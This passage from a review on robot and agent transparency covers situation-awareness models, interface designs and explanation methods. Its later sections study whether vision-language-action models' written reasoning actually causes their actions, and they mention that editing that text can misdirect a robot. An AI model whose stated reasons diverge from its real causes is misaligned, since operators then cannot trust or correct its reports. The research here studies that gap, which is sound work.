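The human's side is harder to build than the agent's. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues suggest adding a chat box to their planning simulation, but note that either the operator would need extensive training or the software would have to be very good at interpreting ordinary language. Software is far better at this now than in 2018, but the operator still has to find time to type. With 20 seconds left at the fork, a single button for "the load is lighter" would be more useful than a chat box, if someone had foreseen the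 need for it.

Operators may also be unable to explain their reasons. An experienced operator may simply recognise a bad situation, as Klein's fire commanders did, and have little more to report than "I don't like that hill". When an operator does give a clear reason, the robot has to decide how far to rely on it. A robot that accepts every correction can burn out its motors if the operator enters the wrong weight, but if it requires proof, the operator can't help it with what its sensors miss.

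A robot can avoid some of this by watching people instead of asking them. The Autonomous Squad Member observes its human squad and displays its inference about what they are doing, so a soldier can see when the inference is wrong. In 2018, the soldier could not yet correct the robot through the display. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues planned to add controls for this and test them later, so they proposed the two-way model before they had evidence that communication from the human back to the robot helps.

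*Developing Situational Awareness for Joint Action with Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) applies a similar idea to self-driving cars. It proposes that the rider, the vehicle and the two together must all have enough situation awareness for their shared goal. The vehicle should adapt its messages to its own traits, the goal, the rider's traits and current state, and the driving context as these change. A passenger who wants to learn how the car works therefore needs different messages from one who only wants to arrive safely.

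With a team of robots, the designer must also decide which agent the levels describe. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues discuss RoboLeader, a software agent that acts as a go-between for an operator and several robots. Three robots with three levels each would give the operator nine sets of messages, and a go-between could reduce these to three. But its Level 1 message might be "change the convoy's route", with nothing about the hot motor in the last vehicle. The operator would then see only RoboLeader's summary, and would need some way to get information about each robot.

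### SAFE-AI

The SAT model gives designers a list of information to present, but it doesn't identify which items a particular user needs. Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, start from those needs. They argue that explainable AI research aims to give people the information they need about a system, and that human factors researchers have long had methods for identifying it. In SAFE-AI, the designer works out what the user has to perceive, comprehend and project about the system, then chooses explanations that provide that information.

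Explanations for perception describe what the system is doing or has done, including its inputs and outputs. Explanations for comprehension give the user the reasons for this behavior. Explanations for projection describe what the system will do next, or what it would do if circumstances were different. For the supply robot, these might be "motor temperature 85 degrees, hill ahead, route B selected", "the hill would overheat the motors", and "will return to route A if the motors cool to 70 degrees".

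Level 3 of the SAT model mainly covers the mission's predicted outcome, including the arrival time and chance of success, whereas projection in SAFE-AI concerns whether the user can predict the system's behaviour, including behaviour that may never occur on this journey. An operator who knows about the 70-degree rule won't be surprised when the robot turns back, and can use the rule to predict its behaviour on later journeys.

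Starting from what users need to know also lets evaluators turn each need into a question and test whether the explanation enables people to answer it. Sanneman and Shah also discuss workload and trust, since an explanation might improve people's answers but take too long to read, or lead them to trust the system more than they should.

Zhou (2022) describes a similar framework for drivers of highly automated cars, with explanations that support perception, comprehension or projection in unexpected situations. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* reports an online test with 100 people, based on Endsley's SAGAT method. The questions covered both the road and the car's software, such as which inputs the software was using. Participants watched replays of drives on public roads in Las Vegas, in which a safety driver drove the car manually while the explanation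 software ran in the background. The replays were more realistic than a simulator, but participants could not affect what the car did.

### Do the levels have clear boundaries?

Skraaning and colleagues conclude that it would be "premature to accept SAT as either verified or validated". In their usage, verifying the model means checking that an interface implements its levels, and validating it means checking that the levels improve performance, trust and awareness as predicted. They found problems with both, and the problems are connected because if two interfaces have different things in Level 3, an experiment with one is little evidence about the other. Bhaskara and colleagues independently noticed the same inconsistencies in a 2020 review.

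Some of the overlap dates from the 2014 report, in which Chen and colleagues list the agent's past performance under both Level 2 and Level 3. They also write that when a vehicle loses contact with its operator, the interface should show where this happened, where the vehicle was heading, and where it will go now. They put all of this in Level 2, although it describes the vehicle's position and intentions, not its reasons.

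Researchers have also placed the age of information at different levels. The 2014 report gives an outdated weather report as an example of a Level 3 limitation. In a later experiment, RoboLeader recommended rerouting a convoy because of fog, and one version of its message added that the fog report was an hour old. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues present this detail as additional reasoning, which would make it Level 2.

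Uncertainty is the most troublesome part of the SAT model. The model links it to projections, but Bhaskara's descriptions of the early studies show that experimenters have handled it in different ways.

| Experiment | What the fullest display added to the plan and its reasons | Where uncertainty appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Uncertainty about the plan, such as the unknown effect of fog on speed | Inside Level 3 |
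| Stowers and colleagues | The projected success of each plan, then uncertainty | In a separate step after Level 3 |
| Selkowitz and colleagues (the robotic mule) | Predicted use of resources, then uncertainty | In a separate step after Level 3 |
| Wright and colleagues (the convoy) | The age of the report behind the recommendation | Nowhere |

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues use the label "SAT 1+2+3" for a condition in both Mercado's and Selkowitz's experiments. According to Bhaskara, Mercado's team added information about uncertainty to the agent's reasons, while Selkowitz's team added predicted outcomes. If participants do better in both conditions, readers may conclude from the shared label that the experiments agree, when they may have found two separate effects.

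A robot can be uncertain about the present as well as the future. The robotic mule's display, for example, drew a larger, fainter field around a hazard when the robot was unsure exactly where the hazard was. The supply robot may be unsure about its status (where it is), its reasons (whether the object ahead is grass or a wall) and its projections (how much charge it will have left on arrival). It seems better to include the relevant uncertainty in each message than to collect all of it in Level 3 or give it a level of its own.

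Defenders of the model can reasonably reply that a robotic mule and a convoy adviser do different jobs, so their displays should differ. According to Bhaskara, only three of the five early studies used the SAT model to define their steps. Wright's convoy study was not one of them, so its treatment of the fog report is weaker evidence against the model than the differences between Mercado's display and Selkowitz's. Defenders can also argue that a fact properly belongs to two levels when it answers two questions. "Motor temperature 85 degrees" describes the robot's status and is also part of its reason for avoiding the hill.

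That last reply helps designers more than experimenters. A designer can use the levels as questions to check that the operator will be able to answer what, why and what next, without worrying about which level is responsible for the benefit. An experimenter measuring the effect of Level 2 has to remove the reasons from one display. If that display still shows a red temperature gauge and a steep hill ahead, many participants will work out the reason, and Level 2 will seem to contribute less than it does.

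Skraaning and colleagues consider the evidence on situation awareness sparse and any effects weak. They also recommend including a control condition, because the studies mostly compared some SAT information with more of it. Without a group that sees no SAT information, nobody can tell how much Level 1 contributes by itself. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues read the results of their own projects more favourably and call the model an effective tool. Bhaskara calls it "a good starting point" and asks for research on which information helps in which situations. Experimenters could help by publishing the exact messages participants saw, so that others can compare displays without relying on the level numbers.

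## How are the three levels turned into screens, speech, lights and movement?

Once a designer has decided what the operator needs to know, their definition of transparency tends to determine how they convey it. Suppose three designers work on the supply robot's right turn at the fork. One treats transparency as a quality of the interface and writes a message for the operator's screen. Another wants the robot to be expressive and fits a flashing light to its right-hand side. The third wants legible movement and makes the robot swing right early, so that anyone ahead can tell which track it will take. The operator is three kilometres away and receives only the message, while a person on the track has no screen and must rely on the light and the early swing.

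Some robots therefore use several channels, as the meat-cutting robot does with its LEDs and screen.

### Making limits visible

Chen and colleagues turn to ecological interface design for the form of the operator's screen. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed this approach around 1990, first for nuclear power plants. The designer starts with the limits that the work imposes, rather than with what users ask for, and draws those limits on the screen so that operators can see when a plan would break one.

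To find the limits, the designer describes the work at five levels. For the supply robot, the top level is the purpose, which is to deliver the supplies on time and get the robot back. The second is the laws that govern success, such as the fact that charge used on one hill is not available for the next. The third is the processes (driving and cooling), the fourth is the equipment that carries them out (motors and battery), and the fifth is the equipment's location and condition. An ordinary battery gauge covers only the equipment, so an operator who sees "48%" has to work out whether that is enough.

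Cha, Barnes and Chen (2019), in *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs*, describe a display for drone swarms that shows the operator how far a drone can go. A yellow line on the map marks where a drone could reach its next waypoint but not return to base, and a red line marks where it could not reach the waypoint. If the supply robot's map had similar lines and the field post lay between them, the operator would see at once that the robot could deliver but not get home.

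Chen and colleagues report that studies consistently found that ecological displays helped operators understand and predict agents. Cha and colleagues describe a case from the petrochemical industry in which operators scored higher and diagnosed faults better with an ecological display than with the existing one. Comparison with an existing display is a fairly easy test to pass, because almost any careful redesign might be an improvement.

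Such a display can't correct the robot's errors, though. If the robot mistakes tall grass for a wall, the display will show a wall.

### A screen for a soldier: the Autonomous Squad Member

The Autonomous Squad Member (ASM), the simulated robotic mule, accompanies an infantry squad, carries the squad's equipment and helps the soldiers keep track of their surroundings. Its operator is a soldier who may come under fire and has time only to glance at the screen.

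In 2014, Chen and colleagues proposed showing the robot's reasoning with three kinds of icon on an aerial view of its possible routes. A "need" icon, such as a blue phone mast for expected signal strength, marks information the robot lacks. A "hazard" icon marks something that could harm the robot, such as rough ground that might overheat it. An "affordance" icon, such as a green eye, marks a clear line of sight. The need icons are the most unusual, because they show the soldier what to find out for the robot.

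For projections, they planned to use "trendicons", which combine several quantities in one symbol. A triangle shows whether something is rising or falling, and its colour shows the overall state of the system. To show uncertainty, they considered changing an icon's opacity or size, moving it away from the centre, or breaking up its shape.

The team's later screens were simpler. In the first, coloured panels rated the robot's resources as good, medium or poor. Rings on the map showed where enemy fire, rough ground or jammed communications would affect the robot. The rings were red if it would lose resources as a result and green if not. Another panel showed predicted losses, and faint colours indicated the robot's uncertainty.

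The second version replaced most of this with a short row of icons for the current plan, the main motive and the predicted outcome. Beside the battery symbol, one solid square and one faint square meant that the robot would certainly lose one level of charge and might lose a second. A soldier can understand this without reading a number. However, Cha and colleagues note that a single motive doesn't show how the robot weighed its other goals.

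A third version added a second row showing the evidence behind the first row. For example, if the squad drops to the ground to crawl under an obstacle and the robot concludes that someone is shooting, the top row shows that the robot is taking evasive action. If the row below shows "squad lying down", a soldier can see which observation the robot misread.

### A screen for a planner: IMPACT

IMPACT (Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies) lets a person at a desk direct many uncrewed vehicles on land, at sea and in the air. The operator can call a "play", a ready-made manoeuvre with a short name, and software works out which vehicles should carry it out and how.

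The 2014 proposals for IMPACT mostly aimed to show why the software chose particular vehicles. The operator may wonder, for example, why it passed over the nearest one. In a design that Chen and colleagues took from Kilgore and Voshell, larger icons represent vehicles that can arrive sooner, and fainter icons those less suited to the mission. If the nearest vehicle has a faint icon, it probably lacks the right equipment. The operator could find the same facts in a menu, but would have to remember them after closing it.

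Fuel appears as a grid of blocks, so the operator can see whether a plan uses too much without doing the subtraction. Suppose a vehicle's full tank is 20 blocks, 12 remain, and it is ordered to refuel before it drops below three. A red line marks this limit. A plan that needs seven blocks leaves five, so every block it uses is above the line. A plan that needs ten leaves two, so the last block it uses is below the line and turns red.

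A timeline gives each vehicle a row, with longer bars for longer tasks, so the operator can see when each vehicle will finish and which will be free. If a vehicle loses contact, a red cross marks the point on its route where this happened, and dashed lines show its old and new courses.

On the screens the team built for experiments, the software recommended plan A and offered plan B as an alternative. The first version showed the factors behind each plan as pie charts, one above the other, so participants had to look back and forth to compare them. Participants also made little use of the map. The second version put both plans on the same four scales, for time, coverage, fuel and capability. A circle marked each plan's result on each scale, with better results higher up. The scales ran from left to right in order of importance, and the factors that the software gave less weight had narrower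 scales. A hollow circle meant the result was uncertain, and text beside it gave the reason.

The shared scales make it easy to spot when the software weighs the criteria differently from the operator. If the software ranks time first but the operator cares most about fuel, the operator can see that plan B is higher on the fuel scale and choose it. This would take much longer if the screen showed only a total score for each plan.

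The meanings of size and opacity changed between the proposals and the finished screens.

| Visual feature | Meaning in the 2014 report | Meaning in the screens built later |
|---|---|---|
| Large vehicle icon (IMPACT) | Can arrive soon, or suits the plan well | Fast vehicle |
| Faint vehicle icon (IMPACT) | Poorly suited to the mission | Uncertain capability or arrival time |
| Faint symbol (ASM) | More certain, since the report lists greater opacity as a sign of uncertainty | Less certain |

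The last entry in the middle column may be a slip, because people more naturally link faintness with doubt. Operators could learn any of these codes, but an operator who switched screens might make a serious mistake. A faint icon is a reason to choose another vehicle if it means "unsuitable", but to find out more if it means "uncertain". Designers should give each feature one meaning across all the screens an operator uses.

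### How to show uncertainty

Chen and colleagues concede that the research on displaying uncertainty is far from clear. They advise designers to consider ranges or confidence limits instead of bare probabilities, prefer graphics to numbers for comparing uncertainties, describe military outcomes in terms of success, and train users to interpret the resulting displays.

One argument against showing probabilities alone is that people misjudge extreme ones. A rise in the chance of success from 95 to 99 per cent looks small, but it cuts the risk of failure to a fifth of what it was. How well people use probabilities also depends on the context. In one experiment, people made worse basketball bets when given numerical probabilities than when given verbal descriptions. Some researchers have found that people reason better with frequencies, such as "19 times in 20", but others have found no improvement.

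Graphics have worked better, though not always. In an experiment that Cha and colleagues describe, people had to tell hostile objects, shown as a skull and crossbones, from friendly ones, shown as a dove. The icon was blurred when the computer's identification was uncertain. People identified objects better with blurred icons alone than when probabilities were added. In air traffic control, showing the likely range of an aircraft's speed and heading worked better than showing the system's single probability estimate, but adding the projected path did not significantly improve accuracy.

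A blurred icon is enough if the operator only needs to know which of two things is less certain. But the supply robot's operator may need to compare a forecast with a fixed limit, which blur can't show. For the earlier battery forecast, a bar from 13 to 23 per cent with a line at the 15 per cent reserve would show that the plan may break the limit. Graphics can also contain too much information. Chen and colleagues describe an icon that combines five kinds of evidence about trust, and warn that users would have to memorise too many combinations.

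The advice about success comes from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, in which people treat losses and gains differently. Suppose the supply robot is carrying 100 doses of a medicine that heat can spoil. If it turns back now, 60 doses will survive. If it continues, all 100 have a 60 per cent chance of surviving together, and otherwise none will. Both options save 60 doses on average. People tend to prefer turning back if the screen presents the choice as saving 60 for certain or taking a chance on saving them all. They are more inclined to continue if it presents the same choice as losing 40 for certain or taking a chance on losing none.

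Describing outcomes as successes therefore makes operators more cautious but doesn't make them unbiased. This wording seems sensible if the main danger is that they will risk a whole cargo to avoid a small loss. An operator who turns back too readily might do better with both descriptions. Graphics don't solve this problem, since Chen and colleagues report that people remain averse to losses shown as pictures.

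Cha and colleagues suggest that simply marking an outcome as uncertain can be useful, especially with a reason such as "condition of the road near the east gate unknown". An operator given that reason knows which road to ask about, but can't act on a figure of 70 per cent. Cha and colleagues also found uncertainty information more useful to people planning with IMPACT than to soldiers who had to react quickly to the ASM.

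### Lights on the robot's body

Lights can inform people near a robot, who usually can't see its operator's screen. In *Mobile service robot state revealing through expressive lights* (2018), Baraka and Veloso describe the lights they fitted to CoBot, a wheeled robot that carries objects and escorts visitors around a university building. CoBot can't press lift buttons, so it depends on passers-by for help.

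A strip of lights can't show everything that CoBot's software records, so Baraka and Veloso grouped the robot's states into three classes: making progress towards a known goal, interrupted, and waiting for a person. When several states apply, the lights show the one that comes first in a fixed order. For example, if CoBot is escorting a visitor and something blocks its way, the lights show that it is blocked.

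They asked 38 people with expertise in robotics, design or engineering to choose a pattern, speed and colour for one situation from each class. The most popular choice for waiting was a slow, soft blue "siren". For a blocked path, it was a red "push", which brightens quickly and fades slowly, as if the robot were pushing against the obstacle. For progress, it was a bar that fills from the bottom. The preference for the red push was weak, since chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eleven.

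The experts also preferred red and green for the progress bar. But when the robot was in use, people who had learned that red meant "blocked" were confused to see it there. Baraka and Veloso replaced the red with a faint dark blue, which also helps people who can't tell red from green. A second strip around CoBot's base still used red for high speed, although red near the top meant that the robot had stopped.

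In the next study, 42 other people watched nine online videos of CoBot in ambiguous situations, such as standing in front of a lift or stopping in a corridor. Half saw the lights on and half saw them off. After each video, they chose one of four explanations of what the robot was doing or why. Those who saw the lights on were right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for those who saw them off. None had been trained in the light patterns, and most had little experience with robots. The videos left out the robot's speech and screen and gave few other clues, so the lights would probably help less in an ordinary corridor.

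The lights did not make people significantly more confident in their answers. Baraka and Veloso report that trust in robots rose more in the group that saw the lights. But they asked whether participants would now trust robots less, and someone who disagreed may have trusted them only as much as before.

They then tested whether the lights affected people's behaviour as well as their understanding. They placed CoBot in front of lifts on three floors, with a written request for help on its screen, and recorded whether people pressed the button for it. They report that lights can have a desirable effect on such cooperation.

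People's opinions of a light pattern are a poor guide to whether it works. *The Power of Color* (2018) describes a study of lights that signalled where a flying robot intended to go. Participants believed that all the patterns made the robot a better partner, but only some patterns helped them understand its intention more quickly and accurately.

CoBot's red pulse also looks the same whether a person is in the way, a user has pressed pause or a sensor has failed. In SAT terms, the lights show that the robot has stopped (its status) but not why (its reasoning). CoBot partly makes up for this with speech and email. When something blocks its path, it says "Please excuse me", and if it is still blocked after a few minutes, it emails its developers.

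### Speech, projected paths and live plans

Speech can give reasons, and it leaves the listener's eyes free. Cha and colleagues give the example of a navigation app that tells a driver about a slowdown ahead before suggesting another route. Without the reason, the driver might ignore the suggestion.

Veloso (2017) wants CoBot to answer questions such as why it is late or what happened by the lift. In her method, called verbalization, the robot turns its own experience into language. The answer can vary, roughly speaking, in how much detail it gives (specificity), which part of the journey it covers (locality) and whether it describes places or raw data (abstraction). A medic who asks why the supplies are late may want only "the bridge was closed", while an engineer may want the position and motor temperature for every metre of one hill.

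Speech takes time and then disappears. At an ordinary 150 words a minute, a 12-word message about the detour takes about five seconds, a quarter of the time the operator has at the fork. If two robots report problems at once, the second has to wait or talk over the first. Giving a short spoken alert and showing the details on the screen would avoid most of this.

A robot can also show its planned path on the ground ahead. A projector on the robot can draw the next few metres on the floor, so that people can step aside without interpreting a code. This works best indoors on a plain floor and would help little on a muddy track in sunlight. An augmented-reality headset can draw the same path in the wearer's view, but bystanders without headsets won't see it. For a distant operator, the software can draw the path over the camera picture. But if the robot's position estimate is off by three metres,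 the line may follow the wrong track at the fork, and it may look more convincing than a marker on a map because it appears to lie on real ground.

ABOD3, software by the Bath researchers Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, shows a robot's decisions directly. It draws the robot's plan as a tree, with general drives at the top and individual actions at the bottom, and highlights each part as the robot's program runs it. In a 2017 experiment, untrained people watched a video of a small wheeled robot. Those who also saw ABOD3 running gave more accurate accounts of what the robot was doing and why than those who saw only the robot.

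ABOD3's highlights come from the running program, so it avoids the fault of the screen that shows "obstacle on left-hand track" as the reason for every right turn. It is more useful for building a mental model than for making a decision in 20 seconds, because the viewer has to find the active branch and understand its labels. It also requires a robot whose plan has such a structure.

### The design choices in order

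The designer can first ask who will use the information, what they have to decide and how long they have. The answers make it easier to choose the SAT levels, the channel, and whether to show the information all the time. The table applies these questions to three people who deal with the supply robot. The times for the medic and the planner are invented.

| Person | Decision | Time | Information | Channel | When shown |
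|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator at the fork | Whether to stop the robot | 20 seconds | New route, short reason, predicted arrival | Sound and a message on the screen | Automatically |
| Medic walking on the track | Whether to step aside | 3 seconds | Next movement | Light on the body and an early turn | Always |
| Planner before departure | Which route to approve | 10 minutes | All three levels, with uncertainty | Map and shared scales for both routes | Outcomes always, details on request |

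Designers can present the same level in different ways. Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey, in *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration*, tested six kinds of visual explanation, two for each SAT level, on 180 people who played an online game about shooting down missiles. Each person saw one kind. Scores ranged from 0 to 1 and combined how many of the dangerous missiles players hit with how well they avoided harmless ones. The changes in score below are from a session without any help to one with the visual explanation but no automatic aiming.

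| Level | Explanation | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shapes that mark threats and non-threats | −0.04 |
| 1 | Numbers that rank the targets | +0.05 |
| 2 | Squares that grow with a target's priority | +0.04 |
| 2 | Lines that show where missiles are heading | +0.04 |
| 3 | Lines that show the agent's planned order of targets | −0.08 |
| 3 | Graph of current performance | +0.01 |

In Daronnat and colleagues' study, both Level 2 designs helped, but one of the two Level 1 designs lowered the score, and the average effect of the Level 1 designs was close to zero. They nevertheless conclude in their abstract that Level 1 explanations led to better performance. The particular picture seems to have mattered at least as much as the level. The game had no robot, and its players were not trained operators, so the numbers themselves would not apply to the fork.

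There is also little evidence on which channel to choose. Wallkötter and colleagues note that words can express a great deal but take time to interpret, and that few researchers have compared them with other signals. These comparisons often find no significant difference. Wallkötter and colleagues found no papers on beeps or tone of voice. Daronnat and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people responded about three times faster to icons than to letters and numbers when the situation changed quickly. Icons are that fast only if the operator already knows them. A designer can draw an icon for "low battery", but a message such as "possible grass, classified as wall" probably needs words.

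Whether to show something automatically or on request depends partly on whether the operator would know to ask. A planner comparing two routes can see that one is slow and ask why, but an operator busy with another robot can't ask about a turn they haven't noticed. The supply robot should therefore announce any departure from the approved route automatically, and show its laser readings only when the operator presses a button.

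## Can a robot that runs on a learned model show its real reasons?

A screen can show the reason for a detour only if the robot's software can supply one. Level 2 of the SAT model, which follows the belief-desire-intention account, assumes that the agent has goals and beliefs that an interface can read out. A route planner fits this description because it stores its goal, its map and a score for each route as separate items. A neural network that turns camera images directly into motor commands does not fit it, because the network contains millions or billions of numbers, none of which simply means "avoid the wall".

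Many newer robots run on networks of this kind. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes in camera images and an instruction, such as "turn on the stove", and produces the robot's movements. Engineers usually start with a network trained on pictures and text from the internet, then train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks. If such a network drove the supply robot, the robot could turn right at the fork without storing anything that corresponds to "tall object on left-hand track". To still show a reason, a designer can add an explicit planner, use a separate program that explains the network from outside, or train the network itself to produce written reasons.

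### Reading the reason out of a planner

Sado and colleagues distinguish deliberative agents, which plan with an internal model of the world, from reactive ones, which respond to what they sense without such a model. A deliberative agent is easier to explain because it can keep a log of its beliefs, goals and actions, which the software can search for the belief or goal behind a given action. In their example, a boy opens a window because he believes someone is outside, or because he wants to see who it is. The supply robot could report a belief, such as "wall on left-hand track", or a goal, such as "trying to reach the post on time". The belief is more useful to the operator, who already knows the goal.

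A reason from the log is accurate as long as the message comes from the record that the planner used, but it covers only the planner's decision. In many robots, a neural network labels the objects in the camera picture and a planner chooses a route around them. The log can then show that the robot turned right because its map contained a wall, but not why the network labelled tall grass as a wall. This may be enough at the fork, since an operator who reads "wall" can look at the picture and see grass.

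### Explaining the robot from outside

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate process that runs after the decision or alongside it. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) describes a system that produces such explanations by summarising a robot's behaviour. Hayes and Shah applied it to controllers with hand-written rules and to controllers that had learned by trial and error, including deep neural networks.

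A programmer names the robot's actions and writes a list of yes-or-no statements about its situation, such as "a tall object is ahead" or "the motors are hot". The system then records the robot's states and actions while the robot works or runs in simulation. Suppose the system has recorded the supply robot at 400 forks.

| Tall object ahead | Motors hot | Forks | Times the robot left the approved route |
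|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| Yes | No | 40 | 40 |
| No | Yes | 20 | 20 |
| No | No | 330 | 0 |

If the operator asks when the robot leaves the approved route, the system collects the 70 states in which it did so. It then looks for a short combination of statements that is true in those states and false in the rest. "A tall object is ahead" is true in 50 of them, and "the motors are hot" in 30. Joining the two with "or" covers all 70 and none of the other 330. The system uses a sentence template to turn this combination into the answer "I leave the approved route when a tall object is ahead or the motors are hot." It can also explain why the robot did not leave the route at a particular fork, by comparing that fork with the 70 states.

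The sentence fits every record, but it may be wrong about the cause. Suppose the network reacts to dark ground, and every tall object in the records cast a shadow on the track. The sentence will then fail when the robot meets a shadow without an object, or an object under an overcast sky. The system can't detect this error if the programmer's list has no statement about shadows. Sado and colleagues note that post-hoc methods can explain a decision without following the reasoning that led to it. Designers can therefore use them with almost any controller, but the explanation may have little to do with the decision.

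### Text that the model writes before it acts

In embodied chain-of-thought, the network writes intermediate steps in words before it produces a movement. The words become part of its input, so they can influence what it does next. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers of such models present the text as something a person can read and correct.

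Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a system with two models. If someone asks it to pack a suitcase for London, the first model checks the weather forecast and issues instructions such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The second model, a VLA, breaks each instruction into steps that take a few seconds each. It may also write down simple motions, such as "move the gripper to the left", before making them. In tests on real robots, this writing clearly improved progress on multi-step tasks.

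Google DeepMind also claims that the text makes the robot more interpretable, because people can inspect its plans and predict its next steps, but it describes the evidence as qualitative. Its sample texts mostly give a next step, such as picking up a yellow tennis ball with the left hand, and then describe the motion. In SAT terms, this is Level 1 information about what the robot intends to do. Someone watching could use it to predict the next movement, but the samples rarely give a reason for choosing that step. The first model's use of the weather forecast is closer to Level 2.

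### Faithfulness

A stated reason is faithful if it reflects what caused the action. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves the robot's performance. Reasoning can have either property without the other, so Gemini Robotics 1.5's better results when it writes out its steps don't prove that the steps explain its movements.

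Suppose a VLA model controlling the supply robot writes "tall object on left-hand track, turning right", and the robot turns right. An experimenter can test whether this is the real reason by changing either the sentence or the scene.

| What the experimenter changes | If the robot now goes left | If it still turns right |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence, to "left-hand track clear", with the same picture | The sentence helped to cause the turn | The turn did not depend on the sentence |
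| The picture, by removing the object but leaving its shadow | The object helped to cause the turn | Something else was enough, perhaps the shadow |

The two tests can give different results. Suppose the shadow makes the network write "tall object", and those words make the robot turn. Changing the sentence will then change the turn, but removing the object won't. The sentence controls the movement but is still false about the track, so an operator needs it to pass both tests.

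Foutter and colleagues give a strict definition for driving models that write a scene description (z₁), a justification (z₂) and a decision (z₃) before producing a path (a). In an ideally faithful model, each stage would depend only on the one before it:

P(a, z | picture) = P(z₁ | picture) × P(z₂ | z₁) × P(z₃ | z₂) × P(a | z₃)

Overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right" would then always produce a right turn, because the picture could influence the path only through the words. This seems too strict for a real vehicle, because "turn right" doesn't specify how sharply to turn, so the network has to use the picture again to steer. It would be more reasonable to require the choice of track to depend on the words but allow the details of the movement to depend on the picture.

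Foutter and colleagues also use a weaker standard, behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that the picture, the words and the path be consistent with one another. Evaluators can check this without altering anything. But a model could pass by writing a sensible explanation while computing its path some other way.

Another test, described in *Fast ECoT* (2025), forces a model to act after none, one or more of its written reasoning steps, then measures how far each action differs from the one it would have taken after all of them. A large difference suggests that the missing steps affected the action. It doesn't show that their content mattered in the way a reader would expect, because the interruption itself might disturb the model.

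### What happens when researchers alter the text

Trinh and colleagues tested DeepThinkVLA, a VLA model that writes new text before every ten simulated steps. They used ten tasks, such as turning on a stove, all set at the same simulated table with the same objects in view, so the picture alone didn't show which task the robot was supposed to do. They swapped the names of objects in the instruction, in the model's text, or in both, so "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 trials in each condition and counted how often the robot completed the original task.

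| Instruction | Text before the action | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Objects swapped | 76.5% |
| Objects swapped | Written by the model from the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects swapped | Correct | 59.3% |

The last two rows are the most informative because the robot had the same wrong instruction and starting positions in both, yet correct text raised its success by 48 percentage points. Success rose on all ten tasks, by between 10 and 87 points. The text therefore influences this model's movements but doesn't fully control them. The researchers had predicted that correct text would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of the original rate, but it fell 38 points short.

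The second row is more worrying for an operator. In about three quarters of those trials, the robot completed the instructed task even though the text named the wrong objects. Anyone who relied on the text would have expected it to do something else. The experimenters inserted the errors on purpose, so the result shows that this mismatch can happen but doesn't measure how often a model's own text misleads.

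Altering the text lowered success by only 3 to 6 points in three other sets of tasks, where the scene supplied more of the information that the robot needed. Models also differ in how much the text affects their actions, so evidence about one model's text can't simply be applied to another's. Trinh and colleagues cite a study in which another model, GraspVLA, received text for one task and an instruction for another. It followed the text in 94 per cent of trials and the instruction in none.

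If a robot's text influences its movement, an operator can correct the robot by editing the text. Trinh and colleagues report that in earlier work on embodied chain-of-thought, rewriting a model's text according to human feedback raised its success rate on the hardest tasks from 32 to 80 per cent. This is close to the return channel required in the revised SAT model. Anyone with access to the software could misdirect the robot in the same way.

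### Correct words and the wrong movement

A VLA model can also write a correct plan and fail to carry it out. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, trained one on simulated household tasks. On tasks like those it was trained on, its written plans were always correct, and most failures came from its movements. For example, it might write that it was about to pick up the soup and then grasp the cream cheese.

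Their remedy generates ten possible movements, simulates the result of each, and has a second model check that result against the plan. The robot carries out the first movement that passes. The success rate on familiar tasks reached 94 to 97 per cent. It fell to 45 per cent when the researchers changed the background and camera position, still at least 17 points better than any other method they tried. Outside a simulator, the robot would need a model of the world good enough to predict the results of its movements.

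Wu and colleagues call the mismatch between plan and result a faithfulness gap, but they use "faithfulness" differently from Foutter and colleagues. Wu and colleagues' check makes "picking up the soup" a more reliable forecast of what the robot will do, but it doesn't establish why the robot chose the soup. The check would still help an operator, because a false statement of intention is at least as confusing as a false reason.

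Foutter and colleagues found similar mismatches in driving. They first asked a person to compare the text of two versions of Alpamayo, an NVIDIA driving model, on 200 samples. The newer version, which had been trained further by trial and error, often produced paths closer to an expert driver's even when its text was equal or worse. The researchers then trained their own driving models and used Gemini, a general-purpose AI model, to judge the text on about 20,000 scenes. In a model rewarded only for accurate paths, the path matched the written justification 59 per cent of the time. Adding a reward for consistency raised this to 71 per cent and increased the path error by about 4 per cent.

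They also changed the supposed cause by using image-editing software to add a fire, an oncoming vehicle or a falling cyclist to 66 driving scenes, then checked whether the models' text and paths responded. Across the four models, the text responded appropriately in 9 to 18 per cent of scenes and the path in 15 to 32 per cent. Both responded for the same reason in only 5 to 8 per cent. In one scene with a cyclist, Alpamayo's text stated that the car would yield, but its path steered without slowing down. Another model's text stated that the car should slow down, but its path sped up.

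The model that Foutter and colleagues had trained with a reward for consistency did best, scoring 1.6 times as high as Alpamayo on the combined measure, but there were so few scenes that this amounts to about five scenes against three. The low scores may exaggerate how badly these models would handle real hazards, because Gemini both added the hazards and judged the responses, and none of the models had seen AI-generated pictures in training. But the examples with the cyclist show that a model can describe a hazard sensibly and still choose a poor manoeuvre.

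### Looking inside the network

Since the written text may be unfaithful, some researchers look for the causes of movement inside the network. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, examined the feed-forward layers of two VLA models. The output of such a layer is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

output = Σ fᵢ(x) wᵢ

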